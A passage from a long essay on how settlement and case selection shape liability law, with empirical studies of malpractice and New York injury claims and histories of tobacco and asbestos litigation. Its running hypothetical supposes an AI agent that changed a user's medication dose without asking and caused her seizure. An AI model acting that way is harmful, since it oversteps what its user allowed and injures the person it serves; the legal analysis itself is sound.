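Gillian Hadfield argued in 1992 that even judges who want efficient rules can't find them because, in Rubin's summary, they see a biased sample of cases that depends on the rules already in force. Suppose the law requires 100 developers to add the confirmation step, which would prevent $6 million of harm a year at each one. The step costs 90 of them $1 million each and the other 10, whose products work differently, $10 million each. Requiring it is worthwhile for the industry as a whole, since it would cost $190 million and prevent $600 million of harm. But the 90 comply and stay out of court, while the 10 find it cheaper to pay for injuries. A judge who hears only their cases may conclude that the requirement is wasteful. If the law did not require the step, injured users would have little reason to sue over its absence, so judges might never learn how much harm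 it would prevent.

Even a judge with a fair sample of cases decides them one at a time. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "great cases like hard cases make bad law", because their striking facts lead judges to adopt rules that suit the parties but work badly for everyone else. Schauer (2006) argued in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* that ordinary cases may do this too. A judge may feel compelled to reach the right result in the current dispute, even if its facts are unlike most of those the rule will cover. The risk is greater when the rule is precise and hard to override. After hearing about Ruiz's seizure, a judge might hold that an agent must never change a dose without asking. That rule would protect Ruiz, but it could harm a user whose blood sugar becomes dangerous while she is asleep and can't answer a prompt.

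Solow-Niederman (2024), in *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?*, applied Schauer's concern to the first suits over generative AI. The essay treats these suits as a form of regulation already under way, and credits them with putting problems on the public agenda and revealing information about private systems. However, most were copyright claims, and similar suits were accumulating in just a few districts. A judge might hear three nearly identical class actions against a company headquartered nearby and make a rule that affects many people whom no party represents.

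Existing doctrine narrows the sample of cases further. In *Doe 1 v. GitHub*, for example, the court dismissed privacy claims for lack of standing because the plaintiffs had not identified the specific private information at issue. Solow-Niederman covers events only up to January 2024, before the ruling in *Garcia*, so the mix of claims has since changed. Standing remains a problem, even for richer plaintiffs, when many people share a harm but nobody can show it in a concrete form.

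### Replies to the pessimists

*The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2006) offers a reason for optimism that doesn't depend on wise judges. Its model is a series of appeals over dog bites. The dog's aggressiveness and the crowdedness of the place are each scored from 0 to 1, and an owner who left the dog off its leash ought to be liable if the scores add up to at least 1. The first case raises only aggressiveness, so the first judge can only choose a cutoff on that scale. A later judge has to accept the cutoff but can "distinguish" a new case by holding that another fact, here the crowd, also matters.

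Judges in the model favor either owners or victims, and they change the law only if they dislike it enough to justify the effort. A judge who favors owners can use the new fact to excuse almost all owners. But any judge who distinguishes a case, whatever the motive, also brings a relevant fact into the law. If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, the best rule based on aggressiveness alone is wrong in a quarter of cases, and the best rule that also uses the new fact is wrong in an eighth. Gennaioli and Shleifer show that the judges' biases cancel out on average while the gain in precision remains, so the law tends to improve even when judges are extremely biased. The law becomes fully efficient only under conditions they consider implausibly strict.

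This partly answers Schauer, since a later judge could add an exception for the sleeping user. It doesn't answer Galanter, because the model includes judges' preferences but not litigants' choices about which cases to settle. If the developer settles with every user who was asleep, no judge can add the exception.

A better reply to Galanter is that plaintiffs' lawyers and states are repeat players too. Rubin and Martin Bailey argued in 1994 that plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible for the shape of modern injury law. If a lawyer has 200 similar clients and takes a third of what they recover, a ruling that adds $50,000 to each claim is worth about $3.3 million to the lawyer, who therefore has good reason to care about precedent. But the client decides whether to settle, so Ruiz can take $1.1 million and end the case. The lawyer also gains more from a ruling that increases damages than from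 an order to add a prompt. A state attorney general has no individual client who can settle the case, and Galanter noted that governments sometimes champion the have-nots.

### Evidence that would separate the models

Scholars disagree about whether repeat play matters. Advicenow says later studies have confirmed that the haves keep their advantage, but Lempert (1999) argued in *A Classic at 25* that nobody had yet shown repeat play to be important in litigation. Win rates alone can't settle the question, because large companies are usually rich and well informed as well as experienced.

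If Rubin and Priest are right, courts should revisit and overturn the most harmful rules sooner than other rules. Researchers could test this by estimating the harm each rule causes from injury data rather than from lawsuits. If courts revisit the most harmful rules sooner but keep upholding them, Landes and Posner's objection is probably right.

One way to test Galanter's claim is to compare lawsuits of similar value against the same company, only some of which raise an open legal question. If Galanter is right, the company should pay extra to settle the ones that threaten a bad precedent, especially after it loses at trial and before an appeal. Catherine Albiston looked for a related pattern in suits over family and medical leave. The extra payment should shrink when the plaintiff is also a repeat player, such as a union or a state. If it depends instead on how much each side can spend,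 money is a better explanation than repeat play.

In Hylton's model, the advantage goes to whoever knows more about what happened. Broader discovery should therefore reduce a company's advantage even if the company faces as many future cases as before, and plaintiffs should do better in disputes where they hold the important facts. The problems Hadfield and Schauer describe should persist even between equally rich and well-informed parties that never settle. To detect them, researchers would have to compare the companies that end up in court with the rest of the industry. Testing Galanter's or Hylton's account requires the facts of settled claims, which published opinions mostly leave out.

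## Statistical studies of settled cases, tried cases and published opinions

The facts of settled claims are hard to get because the parties usually keep the terms private, and the court's docket may show only that the plaintiff dropped the case. Researchers also usually cannot observe how a settled case would have ended at trial. Daniel Klerman found an exception in thirteenth-century England, where judges began to disregard settlements in private criminal prosecutions and take a jury's verdict anyway. For a time, juries ruled on cases the parties thought they had settled as well as on unsettled ones. Klerman and Lee report that the share of defendants found guilty was more than twice as high in one group as in the other, so people were clearly not settling at random.

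### Malpractice files reviewed by physicians

Insurers' files are a more modern source. *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006) examined a random sample of 1,452 closed claims from five insurers. Physicians spent an average of 1.6 hours on each file and rated from 1 to 6 how confident they were that a medical error had caused the injury. A rating of 4 or more counted as an error. On that basis, 889 of the injuries came from an error and 515 did not.

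Of the error claims, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of the others. Plaintiffs won 43% of verdicts on error claims, 9% of verdicts on other claims, and 21% of verdicts overall. If every claim had gone to trial and each group's win rate had stayed the same, plaintiffs would have won about 30%. The true figure would probably have been higher, because insurers presumably settled the strongest error claims.

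Klerman and Lee consider this perhaps the best test of whether tried cases differ from settled ones, but it is much less helpful for explaining why they differ. A doctor has a reputation to lose and knows more than the patient about what happened, so either unequal stakes or the doctor's better information would produce these numbers.

The reviewers could see how each claim had ended, because there was no practical way to remove the outcome from the files. They had instructions to ignore it, but if some of them judged a doctor more leniently because a jury had sided with the doctor, that bias explains part of the gap between 10% and 23%. The reviewers also disagreed with each other fairly often. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of reviewers scored 0.63 on whether there had been an error, and only 0.42 in diagnosis cases. Excluding the close calls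 raised agreement to 0.80 and hardly changed the main differences.

An earlier study of New York hospitals led its directors to conclude in 1996 that the merits of a malpractice claim had no bearing on whether it settled. An article from the Cato Institute says tort critics and the press have relied on this finding too heavily. But in the larger sample, insurers paid 77% of the claims involving an error that were resolved out of court and 34% of those without one, so merit mattered a good deal. Studdert and Mello (2007), in *When Tort Resolutions Are "Wrong"*, found that claims without an error were more likely to be paid, and claims with an error more likely to be refused, when the reviewers thought the claim was a close call.

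The files also give some idea of q, the share of losses that an injurer pays. About 27% of the patients with error claims received nothing, and earlier research found that most patients injured by negligence never sue. So q in medicine is well below one, even though hospitals keep detailed records and the injuries are often severe. Ruiz would have a harder time than most patients because she would need the developer's logs to show what its agent did.

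### New York's closing statements

Since 1957, New York courts have required lawyers who work for a share of the winnings to report how each injury claim ended and where the money went. The courts wanted to stop lawyers from cheating their clients. The reports are confidential, but *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (Helland, Klerman and colleagues, 2017) studies, with a judge's permission, those filed in Manhattan and the Bronx from 2004 to 2013. These reports cover 292,689 claims, nearly half of which ended before anyone filed a lawsuit.

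The average settlement was $89,168. Plaintiffs won 29% of the cases that a judge or jury decided, and those who won received $315,187 on average. Counting the losers, who got nothing, the average was $92,534. Plaintiffs whose cases were decided therefore got about as much on average as those who settled, but they took far more risk.

If defendants know more than plaintiffs and settle the strong claims, settlements should be worth more than judgments, but in New York they were not. In *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018) therefore built a model in which settlement is unrelated to the strength of the case, and it fits the data. They also showed that more general versions of the standard models fit. For example, if defendants know more in some disputes and plaintiffs know more in others, the two effects can cancel out.

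Settled and tried cases can also have the same average value but differ in the defendant's conduct, which a judge needs to know about to make a rule. Suppose a developer faces one claim for $100,000 that it has a 90% chance of losing and another for $300,000 that it has a 30% chance of losing. Each has an expected value of $90,000. If the developer settles the first for that sum and takes the second to trial, the settlement will equal the expected judgment, but the court will hear only the case in which the developer probably did nothing wrong. The New York data cover payments and not conduct, so they can't show this kind of selection or whether any defendant also agreed to change its practices.

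### Trial rates, win rates and stakes

Most researchers have no data on settlements and have to work from the win rates of tried cases. Joel Waldfogel compared groups of cases in 1995 and found that plaintiffs won close to half of the trials in groups where few cases, around 10%, reached trial, while win rates varied widely in groups where many did. Klerman and Lee read this as support for Priest and Klein's 50% limit, since trials should be rare when both sides predict outcomes accurately.

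In *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, Chang and Hubbard (2018) looked for the same pattern in about half a million records from Taiwan's civil courts and found what they call strongly suggestive evidence for it. They also tested whether one side's private information pushes the win rate away from 50% as trials become rare, and rejected that hypothesis. This weighs somewhat against the view that better information explains most of what companies gain from settlement, because Taiwan has no broad discovery, so private information ought to matter more there than in the United States. But Chang and Hubbard say the result isn't conclusive, and it counts only against models in which just one side has private information.

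The evidence that unequal stakes affect who wins is fairly weak. Daniel Kessler and two co-authors compared win rates across many types of case in 1996. Where defendants had more to lose than plaintiffs had to gain, plaintiffs won 3.8 percentage points less often. If stakes had no effect, a difference that large would still appear 5 to 10% of the time. Several other factors had more reliable effects, including better information on one side and conflicts of interest between lawyers and clients.

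But researchers can seldom see what is at stake in a single case, so they usually assign stakes by category, for example by assuming that every malpractice defendant has a reputation to protect. This rough measurement tends to make a real effect look smaller than it is.

### Whether experienced companies win more

Galanter's claim about repeat players is easier to test on a company that became one. *Repeat Player vs. One-Shotter* (Hamzehzadeh, 2010) uses a random sample of 226 labor and employment cases involving Wal-Mart from the 1960s to the 2000s. It treats Wal-Mart as a one-shotter until the end of the 1980s and as a repeat player after that. The results support Galanter's prediction that the company would win more often as a repeat player.

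However, Wal-Mart also became much richer over those decades, and employment law changed for every company. Without a comparison to employers whose caseload stayed the same, it is unclear which of these causes explains the rise. Wal-Mart was already a very large employer well before 1990, so calling it a one-shotter until then is questionable.

Chang and Hubbard's study has the advantage of covering many courts and many companies. In Taiwan, corporations won more often than individuals, and parties with a lawyer won more often than those without one. These results fit Galanter's theory and other explanations equally well. Corporations can pay for better lawyers, and they may bring stronger cases, such as claims for unpaid debts backed by a signed contract.

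A comparison of two employment laws suggests that litigants' experience only partly explains who wins. Webber's *Families Are More Popular Than Feminism* cites research on federal courts from 1979 to 2006 in which plaintiffs won 15% of job-related cases and 51% of others. Yet employees who sue under the Family and Medical Leave Act win about 60% of their trials, and win pretrial rulings at roughly four times the rate of people who sue for discrimination. Large employers are repeat players under both laws, and often have the same lawyers. Webber's explanations include judges' politics and an unconscious reluctance to believe claims of discrimination. The leave law may also be easier to enforce because it provides a definite benefit, whereas a discrimination claim often depends on the employer's motive.

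### Cases that end without a settlement or a trial

Priest and Klein got their 99% settlement rate by counting every case without a trial as settled, which is a common mistake. Helland and colleagues think the popular figure of 95% may come from a misreading of H. Laurence Ross's study of car insurance claims from 1962. Only 4% of those claims went to trial, but another 32% ended with no trial and no payment.

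| Claims | Settled for money | Ended with no payment and no ruling | Tried or otherwise decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car insurance, 1962 | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Malpractice, five insurers | 53% | 32% | 15% |
| New York injury claims, 2004–2013 | 84% | 13% | 1.3% |
| New York injury claims with a lawsuit filed | 91% | 6% | 2.4% |

Theodore Eisenberg and Charlotte Lanvers made the most careful estimates for lawsuits of all kinds. They found settlement rates of 57.7% and 71.6% in two federal district courts, roughly in line with the two-thirds that Klerman and Lee give for the country. Even these rates are probably too high. The dockets marked only about 22% of cases as settled, and Eisenberg and Lanvers had to infer most of the other settlements from voluntary dismissals, some of which must have come from plaintiffs who gave up.

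They also found that judges ended about 13% of the federal cases on motions. In New York the share can't have been more than 1.5%. The 13% matters more for the content of the law than the settlement rate does, because a judge who ends a case on a motion usually explains why.

### Opinions under the Family and Medical Leave Act

The Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993 entitles many employees to 12 weeks of unpaid leave and to their old job, or an equivalent one, when they return. The first judges to interpret the Act had no precedents under it, much like judges in AI cases now. In *The Rule of Law and the Litigation Process*, Albiston (1999) analyzed the judicial opinions interpreting the Act to find out at which stages of a lawsuit judges could make rules and which side won when they did.

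An employee who is fired while on leave can do well at every stage of her dispute without producing a single judicial opinion in favor of employees. If the company wins its motion to dismiss, the case ends, the judge explains why the Act doesn't protect her, and she can appeal. If she defeats the motion, the case merely continues. The same is true at summary judgment, except that if she wins, the company faces a jury and has more reason to pay her. If she wins at trial, the jury gives no reasons. And if the company gives her the job back after one letter from a lawyer, no judge hears of the dispute.

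Albiston calls this the paradox of "losing by winning". The Act may work for the people who use it, but their success keeps their experiences out of the cases in which judges interpret the Act. Early opinions can influence later ones, so the effect may outlast the first lawsuits.

Published opinions can come to favor employers even if employers don't plan it. Nancy Gertner, who spent 17 years as a federal judge, argues in *Losers' Rules* (2012) that the court system encourages judges to write detailed opinions when they grant summary judgment and to write nothing when they deny it. Suppose employers ask for summary judgment in 40 cases and judges grant half of the requests. If judges write opinions on 18 of the 20 they grant and 5 of the 20 they deny, employees have won half of the motions, but 18 of the 23 opinions explain why an employee lost. Gertner thinks that reading so many of these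 decisions leads judges to see discrimination claims as trivial and to develop shortcuts for dismissing them.

Gertner's account is based on experience rather than a count of rulings, but it suggests a test. Requiring judges to explain every denial would remove the imbalance caused by their writing habits, but not any imbalance caused by employers settling their weak cases.

Win rates are a poor measure of what the resulting rules require. Competitors can learn of a useful precaution from a case the developer won, and a plaintiff might win a large sum on a point unrelated to safety. The malpractice files could support a better study, because the physicians who reviewed them also considered 17 human factors that might have contributed to each injury. Comparing those factors in the settled claims with those in court opinions would show which dangerous practices judges seldom get to rule on.

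## The tobacco litigation

Companies seldom reveal why they settle some claims and fight others. The cigarette industry is an exception, because lawsuits forced it to publish millions of internal documents, including its lawyers' plans for beating smokers in court. Historians usually divide the litigation into three waves. Individual smokers sued in the first two, from 1954 to 1973 and from 1983 to 1992, and the third, which began in 1994, consisted of class actions and suits by state governments.

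### Forty years without a payment

Engstrom and Rabin (2021), in *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation*, trace the first suit to March 1954, when Ira Lowe, a factory worker with lung cancer, sued R.J. Reynolds in St. Louis. Estimates of how many smokers and families had sued by the early 1990s range from about 300 to over 800. Only about two dozen cases reached trial, and no plaintiff collected damages.

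A smoker who sued had to prove both that cigarettes cause lung cancer and that they had caused the smoker's own cancer, which required a series of expensive medical experts. The companies then argued that the smoker had assumed the risk. According to an opinion published by the Norwegian government, the classic form of this defense barred any payment to a person who understood a danger and chose to face it. Most states later merged it into comparative fault, under which the jury divides the blame in percentages and the plaintiff's share reduces the award. Cigarette companies told jurors both that nobody had proved smoking causes cancer and that the plaintiff had known it does. These arguments often worked, although Engstrom and Rabin point out that they are hard to reconcile.

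The companies also made the suits ruinously expensive. A 1977 industry memo told lawyers to treat every case as a possible source of dangerous precedent and to "refuse to settle any case for any amount". R.J. Reynolds explained in a 1980 memo that if the industry lost or settled even one case, thousands of other smokers would want money, and even small payments to all of them would cost too much. Galanter expected repeat players to settle the cases most likely to go badly for them, but these companies settled none. Their conduct is closer to Shavell's example of a defendant that accepts a trial to discourage other suits.

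In practice, the tobacco companies relied on plaintiffs giving up. One industry lawyer, paraphrasing General Patton, wrote that Reynolds had won "by making that other son-of-a-bitch spend all of his" money. Company lawyers questioned plaintiffs' neighbors, former spouses and childhood friends under oath, while the companies refused to answer simple questions about their own corporate structure. Company lawyers also persuaded judges to issue protective orders, which restrict what a party may do with documents it receives in discovery. Most of the smokers' lawyers worked alone, and these orders stopped them from sharing what they found, so each had to pay to uncover the same evidence.

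### Rose Cipollone's case

Rose Cipollone smoked for 42 years and died of lung cancer at 58, according to the Federalist Society's summary of her case. She and her husband had sued Liggett and other cigarette manufacturers in 1983. Company lawyers questioned her for four days, asking among other things whether she bit her fingernails, and questioned one of her experts for twelve days. Her family continued the suit after her death.

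At the 1988 trial, the family's lawyers produced a 1961 Liggett report that described ingredients in cigarettes as "cancer-causing" and "poisonous", according to Encyclopedia.com's entry *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*. The jury decided that Liggett should have warned smokers before federal warning labels began in 1966, and that its failure to do so had contributed to Rose Cipollone's death. But it assigned her 80% of the blame. New Jersey allowed no damages to a plaintiff who was more than 50% at fault, so the family received nothing for this claim, as a *Tulane Law Review* article, *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc*, explains. The jury did award her husband $400,000, the first damages awarded against a tobacco company, because Liggett had broken an express warranty, a specific promise about its product.

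An appeals court overturned the award, and the case went to the Supreme Court as *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992). The question was preemption, the principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress had required a warning on every pack and had forbidden anyone to demand a different one on the pack. The justices held that a 1969 version of the law blocked most claims that the companies should have warned smokers more clearly after that date, but not claims of deliberate deception. By requiring a short warning, Congress had also protected the industry from jurors who thought smokers deserved a better one.

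The family could have tried the case again, but they dropped it in November 1992, a few months before the new trial. They did so because their lawyers had spent over $500,000 on expenses alone, more than the award the family had lost. A lawyer for Philip Morris told reporters that such cases were "very difficult and very expensive to try".

The cost explains why there was no second trial, but not why the jury held the smoker 80% responsible. Smokers who sued after the mid-1990s had richer lawyers and far better evidence, and some began to win. But outside one group of Florida cases, Philip Morris still won 44 of the 68 smoking cases that reached a verdict between 1999 and 2019. In the Florida group, an earlier ruling spared plaintiffs from proving that cigarettes are addictive and cause disease, or that the companies had hidden the dangers. By July 2019, plaintiffs had won 102 of those trials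 and lost 102, and another 54 had ended in mistrials. Money and evidence probably explain why plaintiffs went from no wins to some. The remaining losses owe a good deal to the belief that smokers are responsible for what smoking does to them, which Engstrom and Rabin also find in opinion polls.

### Leaked documents and a plaintiff that had never smoked

In 1993 whistleblowers began releasing the industry's internal papers. Brown & Williamson sued a paralegal whom it accused of stealing some of them, but members of Congress obtained copies. According to the U.S. Surgeon General, the papers showed that manufacturers had known for decades that tobacco was addictive and caused cancer, and had concealed the evidence.

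About sixty of the country's leading plaintiffs' firms then put in $100,000 each for a class action, *Castano v. American Tobacco*, on behalf of some 90 million people. Many of the firms had made their money from asbestos suits, and for the first time the plaintiffs could match the industry's spending. They sued over addiction instead of cancer, so they did not have to prove what had caused each person's illness. A trial judge approved the class, but in 1996 an appeals court rejected it under the rules for class actions because the relevant law varied too much from state to state.

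In May 1994, Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, filed a different kind of suit, to recover what the state had spent on medical care for poor smokers. Because the state was suing over its own costs rather than a smoker's injuries, the companies could not argue that the plaintiff had chosen the risk or investigate the plaintiff's private life. Moore hired experienced private lawyers for a share of any winnings, so the state could afford a long case.

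Nobody knew whether the legal theory was sound. A state doesn't ordinarily have a claim of its own when a company injures a resident, and Engstrom and Rabin consider the states' argument shaky. But judges in Mississippi and Minnesota refused to dismiss the suits in 1995, which allowed discovery to begin. The Minnesota case alone produced about 35 million pages of documents. They showed that companies had manipulated nicotine levels, paid for misleading research and cultivated teenagers as "replacement" smokers. By the summer of 1997 most states had sued, and the industry was spending over $600 million a year on lawyers.

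The documents, the money and the new kind of plaintiff all arrived within about two years, so it is hard to say how much each mattered. The failure of *Castano* suggests that money alone wasn't enough.

### What the companies agreed to

The industry's first deal with the states, in 1997, would have cost it $368.5 billion. It also included the kind of rule that the final settlement lacks. According to Levy, a Cato Institute scholar who opposed the deal, the companies would have submitted to regulation of nicotine by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and paid penalties if youth smoking didn't fall by set amounts. In return they wanted protection from class actions and punitive damages, which only Congress could grant. Congress raised the payments and left out the protection, and the companies withdrew their support.

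The tobacco companies settled one by one with Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota, the states closest to trial, for a total of about $37 billion. In November 1998 they signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the other 46 states. The agreement ended only the governments' claims, according to the Public Health Law Center's *The Master Settlement Agreement* (2019), so smokers could still sue individually or as a class.

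The companies agreed to pay the states $206 billion over 25 years and to keep paying after that. Each year's payment depends on how many cigarettes they sell that year, not on the past sales that caused the medical costs. Viscusi and Hersch (2010), in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, calculate that this settlement and the four earlier ones worked like a tax of 40 cents a pack.

The conduct terms mostly concern marketing. The companies may not aim advertising at young people, use cartoon characters, rent billboards, sell merchandise with cigarette brand names or pay to have their products shown in films. Some of this required little change, since R.J. Reynolds had retired its cartoon camel, Joe Camel, a year earlier. The companies also had to close their main trade associations, stop lobbying against measures to reduce youth smoking, and provide about $1.5 billion for a foundation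 that runs anti-smoking campaigns.

The agreement also required the companies to support lifting nearly all the protective orders that kept documents secret, and to post the released documents on public websites at their own expense. The archive now holds nearly 15 million documents, and researchers and journalists had used it for over a thousand publications by 2019. Engstrom and Rabin regard this as the agreement's great success.

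The signatories also worried that if they raised prices by 40 cents to cover the payments, companies that hadn't signed could undercut them. So they negotiated a clause that cuts the states' income when signatories lose market share to other manufacturers, as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Multistate Settlement Agreement* explains. The clause takes up about 18 pages in the copy of the agreement posted by the Idaho Attorney General (2018). A state can avoid the cut by passing and enforcing a law that makes outside companies pay a similar amount per pack. Those companies can recover the money only after 25 years, and only if they show they did nothing wrong, according to Viscusi and Hersch.

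The clause also helped extend the conduct terms to competitors by removing most of the price advantage of staying out of the settlement. About 40 more companies later signed, according to the Truth Initiative's *Master Settlement Agreement*. Meta's 2026 settlement over teenage users resembles the tobacco agreement in some respects.

### What it left alone

The agreement doesn't limit nicotine, regulate ingredients or require companies to change how they design cigarettes. The FDA had claimed authority over tobacco in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never granted it. Congress granted it in 2009, in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. Companies now have to report their ingredients and nicotine levels to the FDA, which can regulate what goes into a cigarette. The act also bans most cigarette flavors and descriptions such as "light" and "mild".

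The gap existed partly because a contract between companies and states can't give a federal agency new authority. The parties could still have written a nicotine limit into the contract itself. The negotiations were secret, so it is unclear whether the states pressed for one. But their suits alleged deception and asked for money, and payments that rise with cigarette sales gave them no financial reason to want a less addictive product.

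The federal government also sued, in 1999, under a racketeering law that covers organized fraud. It initially sought to recover about $289 billion in medical spending. In 2005 an appeals court held that the law allowed only remedies that prevent future violations, which ruled out taking the industry's past profits. After a nine-month trial with over 200 witnesses, Judge Gladys Kessler found in a 1,742-page judgment in 2006 that the companies had committed fraud. She barred them from misrepresenting the health effects of cigarettes and from using labels such as "low tar", and ordered them to publish corrections.

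After the judgment, the tobacco companies could still sell the same cigarettes. The plaintiff had ample money and won, so unequal resources can't explain why the judgment contains no rule on cigarette design. The suit was about deceit, and the statute let the judge do little more than prevent further deceit.

### Prices, smoking and the states' money

A pack cost about $2.18 before the agreement, so a 40-cent increase raised the price by 18.4%. Most studies find that cigarette sales fall by 0.4% to 0.7% for every 1% rise in price, which implies a drop in sales of 7% to 13%. Frank Sloan and Justin Trogdon estimated in 2004 that the agreement as a whole had reduced smoking rates by 13% among people aged 18 to 20 and by 5% among older adults.

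These effects are large for a settlement that contains almost no safety-relevant rules, and they come mainly from higher cigarette prices. If the companies had owed the same money as a fixed sum, selling another pack would not have increased what they owed, and they would have had much less reason to raise prices.

The agreement's effect on smoking is hard to separate from the effects of other changes in those years. Between 1998 and 2008, twenty states raised their own cigarette taxes by at least $1 a pack, more than twice what the settlements added. *Tobacco Control Strategies* (Rabin, 2008) attributes the decline in smoking mostly to public information, clean-air rules and taxes, and less to litigation and advertising limits.

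The agreement's marketing terms changed what the companies spent money on. Viscusi and Hersch report that, in 2005 dollars, yearly spending on outdoor advertising fell from $353 million in 1998 to $10 million in 2005, and spending on magazine advertising fell from $337 million to $45 million. But total marketing spending rose from $8 billion to $13 billion. Nearly all of the increase went to price discounts, which the agreement didn't restrict and which offset part of the price rise for smokers.

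Many people expected the states to spend the money on preventing smoking. Of the $56 billion that the 46 states received from 2000 to 2005, including money they borrowed against future payments, 3.5% went to tobacco control and 23% to filling budget gaps. North Carolina gave $42 million to tobacco farmers, and New York spent $700,000 on sprinklers for a public golf course. The agreement didn't say how states should use the money. The American Museum of Tort Law's *’98 Tobacco Settlement* reports one explanation, that directing the spending might have intruded on the legislatures' powers and required their approval. Engstrom and Rabin acknowledge an argument for the states' choices. The states had paid smokers' medical bills with money that could have gone to parks and roads, so they could reasonably spend the repayment on them.

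Borrowing against the payments had a stranger result. In 2003 an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.2 billion to smokers of "light" cigarettes, and the company needed to post a $12 billion bond in order to appeal. Investors feared that it would miss its next payment to the states, and the states' tobacco bonds lost 20% of their value. State governments now had a financial interest in the health of a company they had accused of fraud. (The Illinois Supreme Court later overturned the verdict.)

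### Viscusi's objection and Wagner's defense

Viscusi and Hersch object mainly that the agreement was a tax and a set of regulations that no legislature had passed. Normally, elected representatives vote on a tax, and an agency needs authority from a legislature and must hear public comments before it issues a major rule. A small group of attorneys general instead negotiated the tax and the regulations with the companies in private. Smokers would pay most of the cost, but nobody represented them in the talks. Nobody represented future competitors either, although a new company with a completely safe cigarette would owe the same amount per pack as a company that had lied for forty years.

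They also doubt that the states had a strong case. Viscusi had calculated that smoking saves governments money overall, about 32 cents a pack in 1995, because smokers die earlier, collect less in pensions and use less nursing care. Mississippi's lawyers called this argument "ghoulish" and asked the court to exclude it. No state's suit reached a verdict, and the largest civil settlement in the country's history produced no appellate ruling on the states' legal theory. The settlements therefore left open whether the companies could deduct such savings and whether a state could recover its smoking-related costs at all.

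*Bootleggers, Baptists & Televangelists*, by Yandle, Rotondi and colleagues, describes an old pattern in tobacco regulation, in which moral reformers and a business interest support the same rule for different reasons. Baptists and bootleggers, for example, both gained from bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The clause against outside manufacturers fits this description well. However, Viscusi and Hersch found no firm evidence that the agreement had reduced competition by 2005. Philip Morris had 49% of the market in both 1998 and 2005.

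Bypassing the legislatures was more serious in some states than in others. Twenty states soon raised their cigarette taxes by a dollar or more, so their legislatures evidently did not object to more expensive cigarettes. Five states left their taxes unchanged through 2008, and smokers there paid a charge that their representatives might well have refused to impose.

Wagner (2006), in *When All Else Fails*, argues that when a manufacturer hides what it knows, a lawsuit is sometimes the only way to make its products safe, although most scholars think regulators are better at this than courts. A regulator may not know what information to ask for and may have no power to demand it. A plaintiff's lawyer has a financial reason to keep investigating and can obtain the company's files through discovery.

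The best evidence that discovery can help regulators comes from Rose Cipollone's failed suit. In February 1994 the FDA's commissioner announced mounting evidence that companies controlled nicotine levels to satisfy smokers' addiction, relying mainly on a document her lawyers had obtained through discovery. When the agency claimed authority over tobacco two years later, it drew on three decades of the companies' internal papers, many of them from lawsuits. But discovery helps regulators much less if the documents stay sealed. Protective orders had kept much of this material out of public view for years, and some of the most important early disclosures came from leaks.

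Wagner's argument supports the disclosure terms, while Viscusi and Hersch object mainly to the charge per pack and the marketing limits. The states could have insisted on disclosure without the other two. Whether publishing the documents would have been enough to move Congress is less clear. Engstrom and Rabin think lawsuits can act as a catalyst by exposing what a company did and turning the public against it. They note that the share of Americans with an unfavorable view of the tobacco industry rose from 58% in 1980 to 75% in 1996, but they call their conclusion tentative because much else changed over the same period. Some cities had already restricted smoking in public places because of research on secondhand smoke, with no obvious help from the lawsuits.

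## The asbestos litigation

The asbestos suits that had made money for many of the *Castano* law firms went far better for plaintiffs than the smokers' suits did. Injured workers began to win in the 1970s, their lawyers became rich enough to sustain thousands of cases, and most of the leading manufacturers eventually filed for bankruptcy. The asbestos cases are a good test of how liability affects safety when plaintiffs have money and favorable law.

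### An injury that appears decades later

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire, and manufacturers put it in insulation, cement, floor tiles and brakes. Fibers that workers inhale stay in the lungs and slowly damage them. They can cause lung cancer, asbestosis, a chronic and sometimes fatal lung disease, and mesothelioma, a deadly cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that has no other known cause. Symptoms take about 40 years to appear, according to an estimate cited by RAND, a research organization that published a study of the litigation in 2005.

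The delay between exposure and illness misled even people who were looking for asbestosis. *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the Fifth Circuit appellate ruling behind most later asbestos suits, describes a 1945 study of insulation workers in Navy shipyards. The study found only three cases of asbestosis and concluded that the work was relatively safe, but 95% of the workers had been in the trade for less than ten years. When Irving Selikoff and colleagues examined 1,522 insulation workers in 1965, almost half had signs of asbestosis. Among those with more than 40 years' experience, over 90% had abnormal lungs.

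### The duty to warn and to test

Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 to 1969. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his co-workers believed it dissolved in the lungs. Doctors diagnosed him with asbestosis in January 1969, and that October he sued eleven manufacturers for failing to warn him. He developed mesothelioma and died before the trial, so his widow took over the case. Four companies settled with the family for about $21,000 in total. A jury found six others liable and set the total damages at $79,436.

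The companies argued on appeal that nobody could have foreseen the danger before about 1968, and also that it was obvious to the workers. Cigarette companies relied on a similar pair of arguments for decades, but here both failed. Dozens of articles on asbestos and health had appeared before 1935, according to an expert witness, and Borel had never known that the dust could kill him. The jury found that Borel had been careless about his own safety, but as the court read Texas law, this defeated a product liability claim only if he had knowingly and unreasonably accepted the risk.

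Beyond requiring a warning, the Fifth Circuit held that a manufacturer must know what an expert would know about its product. It must follow the research and test for dangers itself rather than wait for others to find them, with effort proportional to the possible harm. None of the six companies had tested how its insulation affected the people installing it. This duty to test is a safety-relevant rule, and it came from one appeal over a fairly small sum. But a company must warn only of dangers that reasonable foresight and testing would reveal, so one that tests properly and finds nothing isn't liable for failing to warn.

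The court also held the companies jointly and severally liable, meaning that each owed the whole award, less what the others had paid. It did so because nobody could tell which exposure had made Borel ill. Without this rule, a worker who had handled many brands might have recovered nothing because he could not prove that any one of them had made him ill.

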